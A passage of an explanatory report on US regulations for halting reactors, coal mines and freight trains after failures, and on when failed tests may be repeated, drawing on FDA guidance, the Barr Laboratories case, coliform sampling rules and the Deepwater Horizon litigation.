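US rules for reactors, coal mines and freight trains all order a halt after certain failures, but few require everything to stop at once. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operator must shut it down, and only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can let it restart. If a backup generator breaks, the reactor can usually keep running for days during repairs. When methane rises in a coal mine, the machines must stop first, and the miners must leave if it keeps rising. Work can resume once the air is clean enough. A freight train must have every brake working when it leaves its first yard, but it may keep moving if a few fail on the way.

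### Safety limits in a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attaches technical specifications to the operating licence of every US power reactor. These turn the plant's safety analysis into limits on how the operator may run the plant. In an example from NRC teaching material, a safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psi, so the specifications set that as the limit.

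A reactor's most serious limits are its safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactivity. Under eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, an operator whose reactor exceeds one must shut it down, notify the NRC, and record the cause and the basis for the correction. The reactor must stay shut down until the NRC authorises a restart, even if its pressure has returned to normal. § 50.36 does not mention a retest, whereas offshore the District Manager approves only the retest of a failed well.

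The same section requires automatic protective devices set to correct a problem before the reactor reaches the limit, so reactors should rarely reach it. If the operator finds that such a device does not work, it must take "appropriate action", which may include shutting down the reactor.

A safety limit also depends on the calculations behind it. One limit for a typical boiling water reactor requires power to be below 25 per cent whenever pressure is below 785 psi. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes in *The race to resolve the boiling water reactor safety limit problem* how new computer analyses by the manufacturer, GE, showed that one type of malfunction could break this limit by lowering pressure below 785 psi before power had dropped far enough. Earlier analyses had missed this problem because they wrongly assumed that a high water level would shut the reactor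 down first.

Section 50.36 has not changed recently. The text of 9 July 2026 lists no amendment after 30 December 2024.

### Failed and missed tests

Most failures in a nuclear plant involve equipment and happen while the reactor is still well within its safety limits. The specifications therefore also contain limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum level of working equipment the plant needs to run safely. When the plant does not meet one of these conditions, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow whatever remedy the specifications permit. The deadlines for these remedies are in each plant's own specifications, not in Section 50.36. Those specifications mostly follow templates in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*.

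Nuclear plants periodically check that equipment still works, which the industry calls surveillance testing. For example, a typical plant has two diesel generators, each able to power one set of safety equipment if the electricity grid fails. About once a month, the crew starts each generator, checks that its voltage and frequency settle within set limits, and runs it under load for at least an hour.

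If one generator fails, the plant no longer meets the limiting condition, and under the standard template several deadlines begin at once. The operator must check within an hour that the plant's connections to the grid are sound, and repeat the check every eight hours. Within 24 hours, it must either establish that the other generator does not share the fault or test that generator by starting it. It has 72 hours to restore the broken generator. If it misses that deadline, it must shut down the reactor within another six hours. If both generators are out, the operator has two hours to restore one of them.

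After the repair, the operator tests the generator and, if it passes, declares it operable. The NRC does not have to approve this.

The NRC can extend the deadline, as it did for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. On 15 December 2016, one of Unit 3's two diesel generators broke down during a surveillance test, with severe damage inside the engine. The plant's licence allowed ten days for repairs instead of the usual 72 hours, but that was not enough. The NRC extended the limit to 21 days in an emergency licence amendment that month, and to 62 days in another in early January, and the reactor kept running. This differs importantly from a crew talking itself into more time, because the operator could not extend the deadline on its own authority. But the case also suggests that a regulator may extend a fixed deadline when the alternative is a long and expensive shutdown.

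The templates give the operator more time after a missed test than after a failed one. A failed test means at once that the plant does not meet the limiting condition. If the operator discovers that it missed a test, it may delay declaring the condition unmet for up to 24 hours or the normal interval between tests, whichever is longer, while it carries out the test. For a monthly test, the delay could be a month, but any delay beyond 24 hours requires a risk evaluation. If the equipment then fails the test, the time allowed for repairs starts immediately.

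The templates allow a delay after a missed test because equipment usually passes. If a pump passes 99 of every 100 tests, there is roughly a 1 per cent chance that it has a fault after a missed test, so shutting down a reactor would make little sense. After a failed test, a fault is much more likely than not. This reasoning holds only if the operator forgot the test. If an operator skipped tests it expected to fail, the usual pass rate would not apply to them, so the templates do not allow operators to use the delay for convenience.

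### Methane in a coal mine

Air can explode when it contains about 5 per cent methane. The limits in eCFR's *§ 75.323 Actions for excessive methane* are much lower, because the gas can build up quickly and is rarely spread evenly.

When methane reaches 1.0 per cent in a working place or in the passages that bring in fresh air, the mine must switch off electrical and other mechanised equipment in the affected area and immediately adjust the ventilation. Nobody may do other work there until the level is below 1.0 per cent. Monitoring systems may stay on if they are intrinsically safe, meaning they cannot release enough energy to ignite the gas.

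At 1.5 per cent, the mine must also disconnect the equipment at its power source and withdraw everyone except those exempted by section 104(c) of the Mine Act, such as the people needed to fix the problem. This order makes sense because removing possible sparks makes an explosion less likely, and withdrawing people limits the deaths if one happens anyway.

The limits are looser for return air, which carries gas away from the miners. At 1.0 per cent methane, the mine only has to adjust the ventilation, but at 1.5 per cent it must stop work and withdraw the miners until the level falls below 1.0 per cent. A mine may instead use 1.5 per cent as the limit for both stopping and resuming, but only if it supplies at least 27,000 cubic feet of air a minute, monitors methane continuously with an alarm, and constantly spreads rock dust in the return passage during production to make coal dust harder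 to ignite.

The rule also requires crews to take readings at least 12 inches from the roof, floor and walls. Methane is lighter than air and normally collects near the roof, but in a case before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an inspector found more of it near the floor of a coal face. According to FMSHRC (1997), ventilation curtains lying on the floor explained the difference. A miner who measured only near the roof would have got a misleadingly low reading.

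No official has to approve the restart under 75.323. The mine's own people take the readings, and work can resume once the level is below the limit. Self-checking may work better here than it did on the Deepwater Horizon because the mine's people can compare a number with the limit, although a careless reading can still produce a false pass.

High methane is also not usually an offence in itself. In a case before FMSHRC, a company cited federal policy that the mere presence of more than 1 per cent methane does not violate the standards for underground coal mines, since section 75.323 specifies what to do about it. In another FMSHRC case, a mine had found methane above 1 per cent at one face. When the inspector arrived, the crew was cutting power to a roof bolter (a machine that fixes supports into the roof) and hanging curtains to direct the air, which he testified were the proper actions.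 A mine that is not penalised for a bad reading has less reason to hide one, though it still loses production while it clears the gas.

Some rules for metal and other non-coal mines allow a short grace period before evacuation. Under the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Actions at 2.0 to 2.5 percent methane in bleeder systems*, mining must stop on the affected air routes when methane reaches 2.0 per cent. (Bleeders are passages that drain gas from worked-out areas.) The mine must withdraw people if the level is not below 2.0 per cent within 30 minutes, or immediately if it reaches 2.5 per cent.

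Another rule, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), requires miners to withdraw at 1.0 per cent and allows them back only below 0.5 per cent. With a single limit, a level hovering around 1.0 per cent could send miners in and out all day. The gap also makes a small error in a reading less likely to let them return too early.

The coal rule stood in this form on 9 June 2026.

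### Brakes on a freight train

A pipe running the length of a freight train controls its air brakes. A drop in the pipe's pressure applies the brakes, so they stop the train automatically if it separates.

The main check is the Class I brake test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 232.205 Class I brake test* requires the railroad to carry it out where it first assembles a train, and again after certain changes to the cars. A "qualified person", whom the railroad itself trains and designates, inspects the brakes. The general brake requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) require every brake to work before the train leaves. If one doesn't, the railroad must repair it or leave the car behind.

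Once a train is under way, it may not keep moving if fewer than 85 per cent of its cars have working brakes. A train of 100 cars must leave with brakes working on every car, can keep going if up to 15 cars lose their brakes on the way, and must stop if a 16th does.

The railroad must still repair the first 15 defective cars, but U.S. Code's *§ 20303. Moving defective and insecure vehicles needing repairs* allows it to move each one without penalty from where the defect was found to the nearest available place that can repair it. For locomotives, eCFR's *§ 229.9 Movement of non-complying locomotives* adds a time limit. A locomotive that develops a fault on the way may continue until its next daily inspection or the nearest repair point ahead, whichever comes first.

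A suspected leak in a train's brake pipe can also force a halt. Railroads can clear a train by measuring the air flowing into its brake pipe. If the flow on such a train later rises above 60 cubic feet a minute and does not fall back within a reasonable time, the crew must stop at the next available location and look for leaks. If the pipe breaks, the train must stop.

Passenger trains face further levels of restriction, depending on how many of their brakes still work. In the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a train with only 50 to 74 per cent of its brakes working could go no further than the next station, at no more than 20 mph. Passengers could get off there instead of being stranded between stations, and the low speed made up for some of the lost braking.

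The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) changed its brake rules in 2025 and 2026, but apparently not these thresholds. An update in July 2025 was administrative. The same month, the FRA's *Amendments to Brake System Maintenance and Inspection Requirements* (2025) proposed one change to the freight brake standards, to how often railroads calibrate the gauges that measure air flow. Under an earlier waiver, railroads had used digital gauges with a 184-day calibration interval, and 98 per cent had stayed in calibration, compared with 78 per cent before. The final rule took effect on 30 September 2026, according to APTA's *Amendments to Brake System Maintenance and Inspection Retirements* (2026). Another rule that took effect that day lets railroads use 3D simulation for the hands-on part of refresher brake training, according to The Brake Report.

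Both rules turn long-standing waivers into general permission. Railroads can also request a waiver from a test itself. In 2026 one railroad asked to renew its waiver from the brake test for trains travelling 20 miles or less, and proposed a different inspection instead (Federal Railroad Administration, 2026). A waiver can be a useful trial if the agency studies the results before making it permanent, as the agency did with the digital gauges.

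### Why some halts can wait

| Trigger | Scope of the halt | Time allowed | Release authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor exceeds a safety limit | Whole reactor | None | The NRC |
| Reactor loses one of two diesel generators | None at first, then the whole reactor | Usually 72 hours for repair, then 6 to shut down | The operator, after a successful test |
| Coal mine's working place or intake air reaches 1.0% methane | Machines, and all work except fixing the ventilation, in the affected area | None | The mine, once methane is below 1.0% |
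| The same air reaches 1.5% methane | As above, and almost everyone leaves | None | The mine, once methane is below 1.0% |
| Freight train has a faulty brake at its Class I test | The train cannot leave with the fault | None | The railroad, once every brake works |
| Brakes fail on the way, but at least 85% of cars still have working ones | None for the train, but the faulty cars need repair | Until the nearest available place of repair | The railroad, after repair |
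| Fewer than 85% of cars have working brakes | Whole train | None | The railroad, once enough brakes work |

The rules that allow time mostly cover failures that leave some protection in place. A reactor with one broken diesel generator still has the grid and another generator, and a train with five faulty brakes can still stop. But if enough methane builds up in a mine's working place, a single spark can kill everyone nearby, so the mine has to keep methane well below that level.

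The time allowed can depend on how much protection is left. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant loses the grid once in 50 years and a diesel generator fails to start once in 50 attempts. Over 72 hours with one generator, the chance of losing the grid and then having the generator fail is about 1 in 300,000. Over two hours with no generators, the chance of losing the grid is about 1 in 220,000, so the two deadlines allow about the same risk. Running for 62 days with one generator, as the NRC allowed at Palo Verde, would raise the chance to about 1 in 15,000, before counting any extra precautions.

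The calculation assumes that the two generators fail independently. If both have the same bad part, the plant may have no backup while its operator believes it has 72 hours to act. Waiting that long is safe only if the second generator works, so the template gives the operator just 24 hours to rule out a shared fault.

The brake rules also depend on where the train is. Mechanics can easily reach a train in a yard, so holding it there causes little disruption. A train with the same fault on a remote stretch of track may have to move before anyone can repair it. This is why the rules are strictest before departure, even though a faulty brake is no less dangerous afterwards.

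### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a train can create a new hazard. Air leaks out of a parked train's brakes, so the rules forbid crews to rely on air brakes alone to hold an unattended train and require hand brakes as well. In July 2013 a parked oil train whose engineer had set too few hand brakes rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, after its air brakes leaked off. The derailment and fire killed 47 people. A train stopped on a main line can also block other trains. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a train with electronically controlled brakes can move at up to 20 mph in "Switch Mode" after the system has stopped it because fewer than 85 per cent of its brakes were working.

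A reactor also remains dangerous after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat and the cooling pumps still need electricity. This partly explains the two-hour allowance when both diesel generators are out. According to the notes to the NRC's templates, an immediate shutdown could destabilise the grid, which is then the pumps' only source of power. Continuing to run may therefore be safer for a very short time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) also proposed a standard way for plants to modify some of the conditions that force an urgent shutdown.

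The rules for other nuclear plants state the exception explicitly. If a fuel reprocessing plant exceeds a safety limit, section 50.36 requires corrective action or a shutdown of the affected part, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety". Stopping a chemical process halfway may make it harder to control than letting it finish. A similar rule for uranium enrichment in the eCFR makes an exception when a shutdown would increase the risk to the public or the plant's workers.

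Reactor operators also have an emergency exception. In July 1982 the NRC's commissioners voted 5–0 to propose letting operators depart from their technical specifications when doing so was immediately necessary to protect the public, according to *Staff Requirements*, a memo from the NRC's secretary (Chilk, 1982). The exception, now in 10 CFR 50.54(x), applies only if no adequate action within the specifications is immediately apparent.

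An operator that wants to keep producing could abuse an exception like this. But in an emergency there may be no time to ask the regulator, so the operator has to make the judgement itself. Section 50.36 partly addresses the problem by requiring a reprocessing plant that exceeds a safety limit to notify the NRC and record the cause and the basis for its corrective action, whether or not it shut down. If it did shut down, it needs the NRC's authorisation to restart. An operator that uses the exception to keep running does not need that authorisation, which gives it a reason to decide that stopping would be dangerous.

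## When may a failed test be repeated?

An operator may often repeat a failed test, but a later pass cancels the failure only if the operator has shown that the first measurement was wrong or has since corrected a fault. Otherwise the failure still counts, and someone has to weigh it against the new results. US rules for medicines and drinking water cover this in detail because tests of both use small samples whose results vary.

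The word "retest" covers three acts. Suppose a laboratory finds too little of the active ingredient in a batch of tablets. If the analyst suspects that the instrument briefly malfunctioned, he can recheck the suspect measurement by running the same solution through it again. If the instrument was at fault, the laboratory can discard the first result, which showed nothing about the tablets. If he finds no error and tests more of the same sample, he is repeating the test on an unchanged item. The new result adds to the first one but can't replace it, because there is no reason to trust it more. If the firm discovers that it mixed the powder badly, mixes it again and tests again, it is testing after a correction. The first result no longer describes the batch, although it may still be evidence of an unreliable process.

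Only testing after a correction satisfies a halt-and-retest rule, so the kill line test at Macondo did not.

### How repetition produces a pass

Let q be the probability that an unsafe item passes a single test. If the tests are independent, the item fails all k of them with probability (1 − q)^k and passes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one pass is 9.75 per cent in two tests, about 40 per cent in ten, and more than half in 14. An operator that retests until the first pass and ignores the earlier failures will therefore almost certainly clear an unsafe item, given enough tests.

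The operator may have an honest reason to repeat a failed test, since safe items sometimes fail. Suppose the test gives the wrong result 5 per cent of the time for both safe and unsafe items. Allowing one repeat cuts the share of safe items wrongly rejected from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, but nearly doubles the share of unsafe items that pass, from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent. Requiring two passes out of two would instead let through 0.25 per cent of unsafe items and reject 9.75 per cent of safe ones.

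So the danger comes from ignoring failures, not from running more tests. With the same error rates, an unsafe item fails and then passes with probability 0.95 × 0.05, and a safe item does so with probability 0.05 × 0.95. These probabilities are equal, so the two results together leave the operator as uncertain as it was before testing. If the operator discards the failure, the pass appears to multiply the odds that the item is safe by 19.

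The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If a gauge is stuck, repeating the test doesn't make a false pass more likely, but ten passes are no better evidence than one.

### One batch under the drug regulator's method

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how to handle a failed laboratory test in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). An out-of-specification result falls outside the acceptance criteria. The guidance covers chemical tests. It is not binding, but it interprets binding regulations that require a firm to investigate any unexplained discrepancy and to reject finished drugs that fail their specifications.

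In one of FDA's examples, a batch must contain between 90.0 and 110.0 per cent of the labelled amount of its active ingredient, and the first test result is 89.5 per cent. The test uses a composite, a well-mixed sample made from many units of the product.

The laboratory must first look for its own mistakes, if possible before anyone throws away the solutions. The analyst's supervisor goes over the method with the analyst, examines the raw data, and checks the calculations, instruments and reference materials, without assuming a cause. The laboratory might also run the original solution through the instrument again. FDA tells analysts not to finish a test they know they have spoiled just to see the result, presumably because they would be tempted to keep a good one.

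The laboratory may invalidate the 89.5 result and use a new one only if it finds clear evidence, not just a suspicion, of an error such as a wrong dilution. It must still keep the original data and record an explanation. In FDA's example, a thorough investigation finds no laboratory error, so the 89.5 result stands.

The inquiry then moves to the factory. The firm's quality unit, the department that approves or rejects its products, reviews the production records and checks whether the problem has happened before. It finds nothing unusual in how the firm made this batch, and the process has a good history.

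The investigation may also include more tests on the original sample, which FDA calls retests whether or not the firm suspects an error. The firm must set the maximum number of retests beforehand in a written procedure, and should not change that number in response to the results. FDA often wants a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, to run them. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the planned retests, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. FDA introduced these limits because its inspectors had found firms "testing into compliance", its term for repeating tests until they pass and then disregarding the failures without scientific justification.

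Here, the seven further tests give results between 98.8 and 99.1 per cent. The average of all eight results is 97.8, well within the limits, but FDA does not let the firm rely on it because an average hides differences between results. In one FDA example, results of 89, 90 and 91 per cent average 90 and would pass, even though the two later results tend to confirm the first, failing one. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but they vary so much that the test may be unreliable.

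Averaging is acceptable when the approved method already defines one result as the average of a set number of readings and limits how far those readings may differ. A firm cannot start averaging in response to a bad result.

The firm also cannot discard the 89.5 because it looks odd, even though it is more than nine percentage points below the lowest of seven results that differ from one another by at most 0.3. A statistical outlier test would certainly flag it, but such a test shows only that a number is extreme, not why, so FDA does not allow firms to use one to invalidate a chemical result. Biological tests vary much more, and the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), the official book of drug standards, allows some use of outlier tests for them.

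The quality unit therefore has one failure, seven passes and no explanation. FDA says the unit might still release the batch, because the batch's other tests were also consistent with the passing results. This seems reasonable. A well-mixed sample can't contain both 89.5 and 99 per cent, and the gap is much too large to be the method's normal variation, so something probably went wrong in the first test even though nobody found the cause. The quality unit still counts the failure but decides that the other evidence outweighs it, and FDA wants the unit to err on the side of caution in making that decision.

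The same reasoning would not work for a batch that gave 89.5 and then several results of 90.5. If the method normally varies by a percentage point, the passes are no more likely to be right than the failure. When a procedure calls for a series of results and they fall on both sides of the limit in this way, FDA advises firms to treat the average as a failure even if it is within the limit.

A firm can take a new sample from the batch only if it has evidence that the original sample did not represent the batch, such as widely different results from several portions of that sample. FDA calls this resampling. Once the firm has rejected a batch, it can run any number of tests to find the cause, because the batch cannot be sold whatever the results.

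If a batch already on the market gives an out-of-specification result and the product has an approved drug application, the firm should alert FDA within three working days unless it has shown by then that the result is invalid. Unlike an offshore operator, it should not wait until it has confirmed the failure.

### United States v. Barr Laboratories

Much of this method goes back to *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), which Judge Alfred Wolin decided in federal district court in New Jersey. Barr made generic drugs at two plants. FDA inspectors had criticised it in 1989 and 1991 for, among other things, poor investigations of failed tests. When they returned in February 1992, they listed 122 criticisms, many of them repeats. The government sued that June, seeking a preliminary injunction ordering Barr to suspend or recall many of its products, or to change how it made them.

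For years, Barr had rejected failing results only because later tests passed, and had rarely investigated the cause. Barr had improved by the time of the hearings, but its new procedure for chemical tests was still fairly mechanical. If a laboratory investigation found no cause for a failure, two more analysts each tested the same sample. If both results passed and the average of all three was within the limits, Barr released the batch. If the average failed, Barr took a new sample.

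The government argued that a batch fails if a single test result fails, unless the firm can invalidate that result. Barr argued that a batch has not failed until further tests confirm the first result. Wolin accepted neither view. He called the government's position "extreme", because it would mean rejecting a batch if one tablet out of a million failed. He also held that Barr's investigation of a failure could not consist mainly of retesting.

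The arithmetic supports his position over the government's. If a safe batch has a 1 per cent chance of failing any one test, it has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in 50 independent tests. If every unexplained failure meant rejecting the batch, the firms that tested most would lose the most safe batches.

Wolin held that an investigation must start before any repeat tests, because its findings determine what the tests can show. If the analyst made a mistake, a few new tests can replace the bad one. If nobody can find a cause, the firm needs more tests to learn whether the failure was an anomaly or a reason to reject the batch. If the fault lay in manufacturing, the first result was genuine, and further tests cannot improve the product.

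He decided that the number of tests is a matter of scientific judgement, but that the firm's procedure must set a point at which testing ends. Barr's procedure did, but it let two passes outweigh a failure, which was too few, and it applied the same formula to every product regardless of its history. Under that formula, Barr could have released a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91 per cent against a limit of 90, even though the instrument might not be precise enough to tell those numbers apart.

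The number of repeat tests must therefore be large enough, as well as fixed in advance. A batch whose true strength is exactly at the limit passes each test about half the time. It will pass two repeats in a row about one time in four, but seven in a row only about one time in 128. Wolin wrote in a footnote that a firm could not dismiss a failure after passing three tests out of four or five out of six, but possibly could after passing seven out of eight.

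The seven-out-of-eight figure came from an FDA inspector's testimony, not from a calculation, and it can't suit every test. If a test wrongly fails safe items 5 per cent of the time, about 30 per cent of safe items will fail at least once in seven repeats. In *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion*, the statistician Lynn Torbeck still concluded that seven out of eight "may be as good as any", because the industry wanted a number both scientifically justified and simple enough for analysts to follow consistently.

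Wolin was stricter about resampling. Barr had released several batches because a new sample passed, even though the first test and the repeat tests had failed. He held that a firm can take a new sample where the USP provides for it or where evidence shows that the first sample was unrepresentative. Otherwise, the firm cannot use a new sample to release a batch that failed both the first test and the repeats. Taking a new sample gives the batch another chance to pass without explaining why it failed.

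He also told firms generally to avoid averages, especially in tests of content uniformity, which measure how much the dose varies from one tablet to the next. Barr tested ten tablets from a batch of aspirin with codeine, and one contained only 64.8 per cent of the labelled codeine, below the outer limit of 75 per cent. The firm tested another 50, all of which passed, and released the batch, but Wolin ordered a recall. The 50 passes did not show that the low result was a measurement error. The batch may have been uneven, and a patient who takes a weak tablet gets no benefit from the strong ones.

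Wolin ordered Barr to recall 12 of the 15 batches that the government wanted recalled, eight of them because Barr had relied on resampling. He did not order the recall of one batch of the thyroid drug propylthiouracil. Barr had attributed that batch's first result to an analyst's error, documented it, and tested again with the correct reference standards. Wolin also ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had shown that its manufacturing processes worked reliably. Barr could keep selling another 15 products while it showed the same for them, provided it tested every batch by the methods he had set out.

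FDA summarised the ruling for its district offices and put parts of it into its guide for inspecting laboratories, according to *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. Some in the industry thought inspectors then applied it too rigidly. Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented* reported a warning from Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, that firms might drop tests the law did not require in case inspectors misread the extra results. This is a serious objection to counting every failure, because a firm can avoid failures by running fewer tests. It is weaker against a rule that requires firms to investigate every failure but lets them release the batch if the evidence supports it, although firms would still have to pay for the investigations.

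### Why a clean repeat does not erase a positive water sample

Water suppliers routinely test for total coliforms, a group of bacteria. According to LibreTexts' *Microbiology Regulations*, most are harmless, but their presence suggests that more dangerous germs could be getting into the water because of inadequate treatment or unsound pipes.

eCFR's *Repeat monitoring and E. coli requirements* requires a water supplier to take at least three more samples within 24 hours of learning that one is positive. Normally, at least one comes from the same tap, one from a tap within five service connections upstream, and one from within five downstream. If any of these is positive, the supplier must take another full set, and keep doing so until a whole set is clean or it has found enough positives to require a formal assessment of the system.

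The first positive counts towards that assessment even if all the repeats are clean. Under eCFR's *General monitoring requirements for all public water systems*, the State may not invalidate it solely because the repeats were negative. This is probably because the repeat samples contain different water, so they can't recheck the original measurement. If contamination enters the pipes intermittently, it may have passed the tap before anyone takes the repeat samples.

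Suppose a small water system takes ten routine samples a month. One tests positive for coliforms, and its three repeats are clean. Later that month, a sample from another tap tests positive, and its repeats are clean too. Both positives still count, and two in a month are enough to require an assessment in any system that takes fewer than 40 samples a month, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Coliform treatment technique triggers and assessment requirements* (2022).

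Larger systems must carry out an assessment when more than 5 per cent of the month's samples, including repeats, are positive. A system with six positives in 110 routine samples is at 5.5 per cent. If all 18 repeats are clean, it falls to 4.7 per cent and needs no assessment. A large system can therefore sometimes dilute its positives, though this is much milder than discarding them. To limit dilution, the rules count extra routine samples only if the supplier takes them under its existing sampling plan and they represent water throughout the system.

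The State can invalidate a positive result on other grounds, such as improper analysis by the laboratory. It can also do so if the fault lies in a building's own plumbing, but only when every repeat sample from the original tap is positive and every repeat from elsewhere is clean. That pattern shows where the problem is, whereas a full set of clean repeats leaves the first result unexplained. The State may also invalidate a result if it has substantial grounds to believe that something else unrelated to the water in the pipes caused it. It must then name the specific cause in writing, have a supervisor sign the decision, and make the decision available to the public.

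A supplier that misses any of its required repeats must carry out an assessment, just as if it had found too many positives. The laboratory must also test every coliform-positive sample for *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination. According to CustomsMobile's *Violations*, if a routine sample contains *E. coli*, the supplier breaks the legal limit if any repeat is positive for coliforms or if it fails to take all the repeats. If it takes them all and none contains coliforms, it has not broken the limit, but it must still report the original result to the State, normally the same day.

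The assessment is a search for faults in the system and in how the supplier takes samples. The supplier must correct any sanitary defects. If it can't correct them all at once, it must follow a timetable that the State approves. A second trigger within 12 months requires a more thorough assessment, unless the State has identified the likely cause of the first trigger and established that the supplier corrected the problem.

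These rules also cover testing after a correction. Samples that a supplier takes to check its disinfection after repairing a pipe do not count towards the monthly total, so the supplier cannot use them to offset earlier positives. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allowed a State to excuse some systems from extra monitoring the next month if they had fixed the contamination before taking the repeat samples and all the repeats were clean.

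None of these provisions requires the supplier to turn off the water. Several coliform positives in a month were a violation under the older rule, but EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013) replaced that violation with a duty to assess the system and correct any problems found. A supplier now breaks this part of the rules by failing to complete the assessment or corrections on time, so it has less reason to hope that a positive result will go away.

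## What does the law do when a failure is misread, ignored or concealed?

US law punishes people more reliably for lying about a failed test than for misjudging one, even when the misjudgement does far more harm. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven men, one of the two BP supervisors who had approved the negative pressure test pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and a jury acquitted the other. A chemistry manager at a nuclear plant who reported clean fuel samples that did not exist pleaded guilty to a felony, although the fuel would have worked in the plant's generators. Companies can also pay heavily for misreading a test, and the amount depends largely on how careless the misreading was.

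### Honest error and ordinary negligence

An honest mistake can still cost a company money. Under the Clean Water Act, the owner of a well that spills oil owes a civil penalty even if nobody was negligent. For the Macondo spill, the maximum was $1,100 a barrel, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. Ordinary negligence, meaning less care than a prudent person would have taken, does not raise that maximum. Courts can also act against poor testing without finding anyone dishonest, as one did when it ordered Barr Laboratories to recall drugs.

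Negligence matters more in criminal law. Seaman's manslaughter, a federal crime, covers some deaths on vessels. In *US v. O'Keefe* (2005), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, upheld a conviction even though the trial judge had refused to tell the jury that it needed to find gross negligence. Prosecutors still use the charge. In *USA v. Boylan* (2026), the Ninth Circuit affirmed the conviction of the captain of the Conception, a boat on which a fire killed 34 people.

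In November 2012 BP agreed to pay $4 billion and plead guilty to 14 criminal counts, 11 of them for seaman's manslaughter, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Accepts Halliburton’s Guilty Plea in Gulf Oil Case* (2013). BP admitted that its well site leaders had negligently supervised the test and helped declare it a success. Transocean also pleaded guilty, agreed to a $400 million criminal fine, and admitted that neither company had taken further steps to find the source of the abnormal pressure.

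Although no regulation in April 2010 expressly required the test, the District Court held that BP's handling of it broke several general rules, including duties to work safely and to keep wells under control at all times.

### Why the misreading was gross negligence

The maximum civil penalty for a spill nearly quadruples if the spill results from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. For Macondo, the higher maximum was either $4,000 or $4,300 a barrel, because two federal regulations gave different figures and the court postponed choosing between them. The increase could cost BP at least $2.9 billion for every million barrels spilled.

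The government argued that gross negligence is an extreme departure from the care the circumstances require, while BP argued that the person must also have known of the risk and gone ahead regardless. In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier of the District Court adopted the government's definition. He also found that BP's employees had been reckless, so BP would have lost under its own definition too.

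He reasoned from the principle that people must take more care when more could go wrong. He cited an 1822 case in which Justice Joseph Story wrote that briefly leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street is at most ordinary neglect, while doing the same with a bag of jewels is gross negligence. A blowout can kill a whole crew, and BP's staff had other reasons to be careful at Macondo. The well had been difficult to drill, and BP had skipped another test, the cement bond log, which left the negative pressure test as the only remaining check on the cement.

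Barbier then considered how hard the mistake was to avoid. The test was pass or fail, and contradictory readings counted as a failure, so he thought an honest mistake was less likely. Repeating the test would have been very little burden compared with the possible consequences. He concluded that the conduct of Don Vidrine, the well site leader who ordered the crew to carry on, was an extreme departure from the care required.

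The telephone call to Houston strengthened this conclusion. Barbier wrote that Vidrine "likely knew" facts before the call that would have shown a reasonable supervisor the danger, and "absolutely knew" them after BP's engineer Mark Hafle told him that the two pressures could not both be right. Hafle was reckless too, because he understood the danger of misreading the test and failed to investigate when he easily could have.

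Vidrine may have believed that the test had passed, but that would not have cleared BP of recklessness. Under the definition Barbier used, a person can be reckless without recognising a danger that would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the same facts.

It is less clear whether the misreading would have been gross negligence without the call. Barbier's conclusion about Vidrine covers both the misreading and Vidrine's failure to order another test after speaking to Hafle. But the court's *Order as to BP's Motion to Amend the Phase One Findings* (2014) describes the misreading alone as a "single act" of gross negligence. Barbier had also found gross negligence on a separate ground, a series of lesser failures that included drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin. BP's motion that autumn challenged only the second ground, and Barbier denied it.

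### Dividing the blame between the companies

Barbier assigned BP 67 per cent of the fault for the blowout, Transocean 30 per cent and Halliburton 3 per cent. These shares cover the whole disaster, not just the test. Transocean's crew had also misread the test and later failed to shut in the well in time, but the District Court thought BP had contributed to most of Transocean's mistakes. BP had the final say on the test, chose the spacer that probably clogged the kill line, and moved the test to that line. BP also had more time to think, while most of Transocean's other errors came during a fast-moving emergency. Halliburton's 3 per cent was for failing to monitor the well properly. Its cement was unstable, but Barbier found that this had not caused the blowout.

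BP also argued that it should not face the higher civil penalty for misconduct that its management had neither authorised nor approved. Barbier ruled that BP was responsible for what Vidrine and Hafle did, because Congress had removed a similar requirement from the Clean Water Act in 1990.

Barbier thought BP deserved punitive damages under maritime law, and saw no good reason why it should matter whether an executive or a well site leader had misread the gauge. But Fifth Circuit precedent allows such damages only when the misconduct comes from company policy or involves an official who makes policy, so he could not hold BP liable for them. He found that BP would have been liable under the rules that apply in the First and Ninth Circuits. The Fifth Circuit's approach gives senior managers a reason to leave difficult test results to people below them.

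### The prosecutions of Kaluza and Vidrine

Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, the other well site leader, each initially faced 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter and 11 of involuntary manslaughter, according to Energy Voice. The trial judge dismissed the seaman's manslaughter counts because neither man fell within the statute, which covers certain people "employed on" a vessel. The Fifth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Kaluza*, although it described the two as the highest-ranking BP employees on the rig. BP had already pleaded guilty to seaman's manslaughter, partly because of how the two men had supervised the test.

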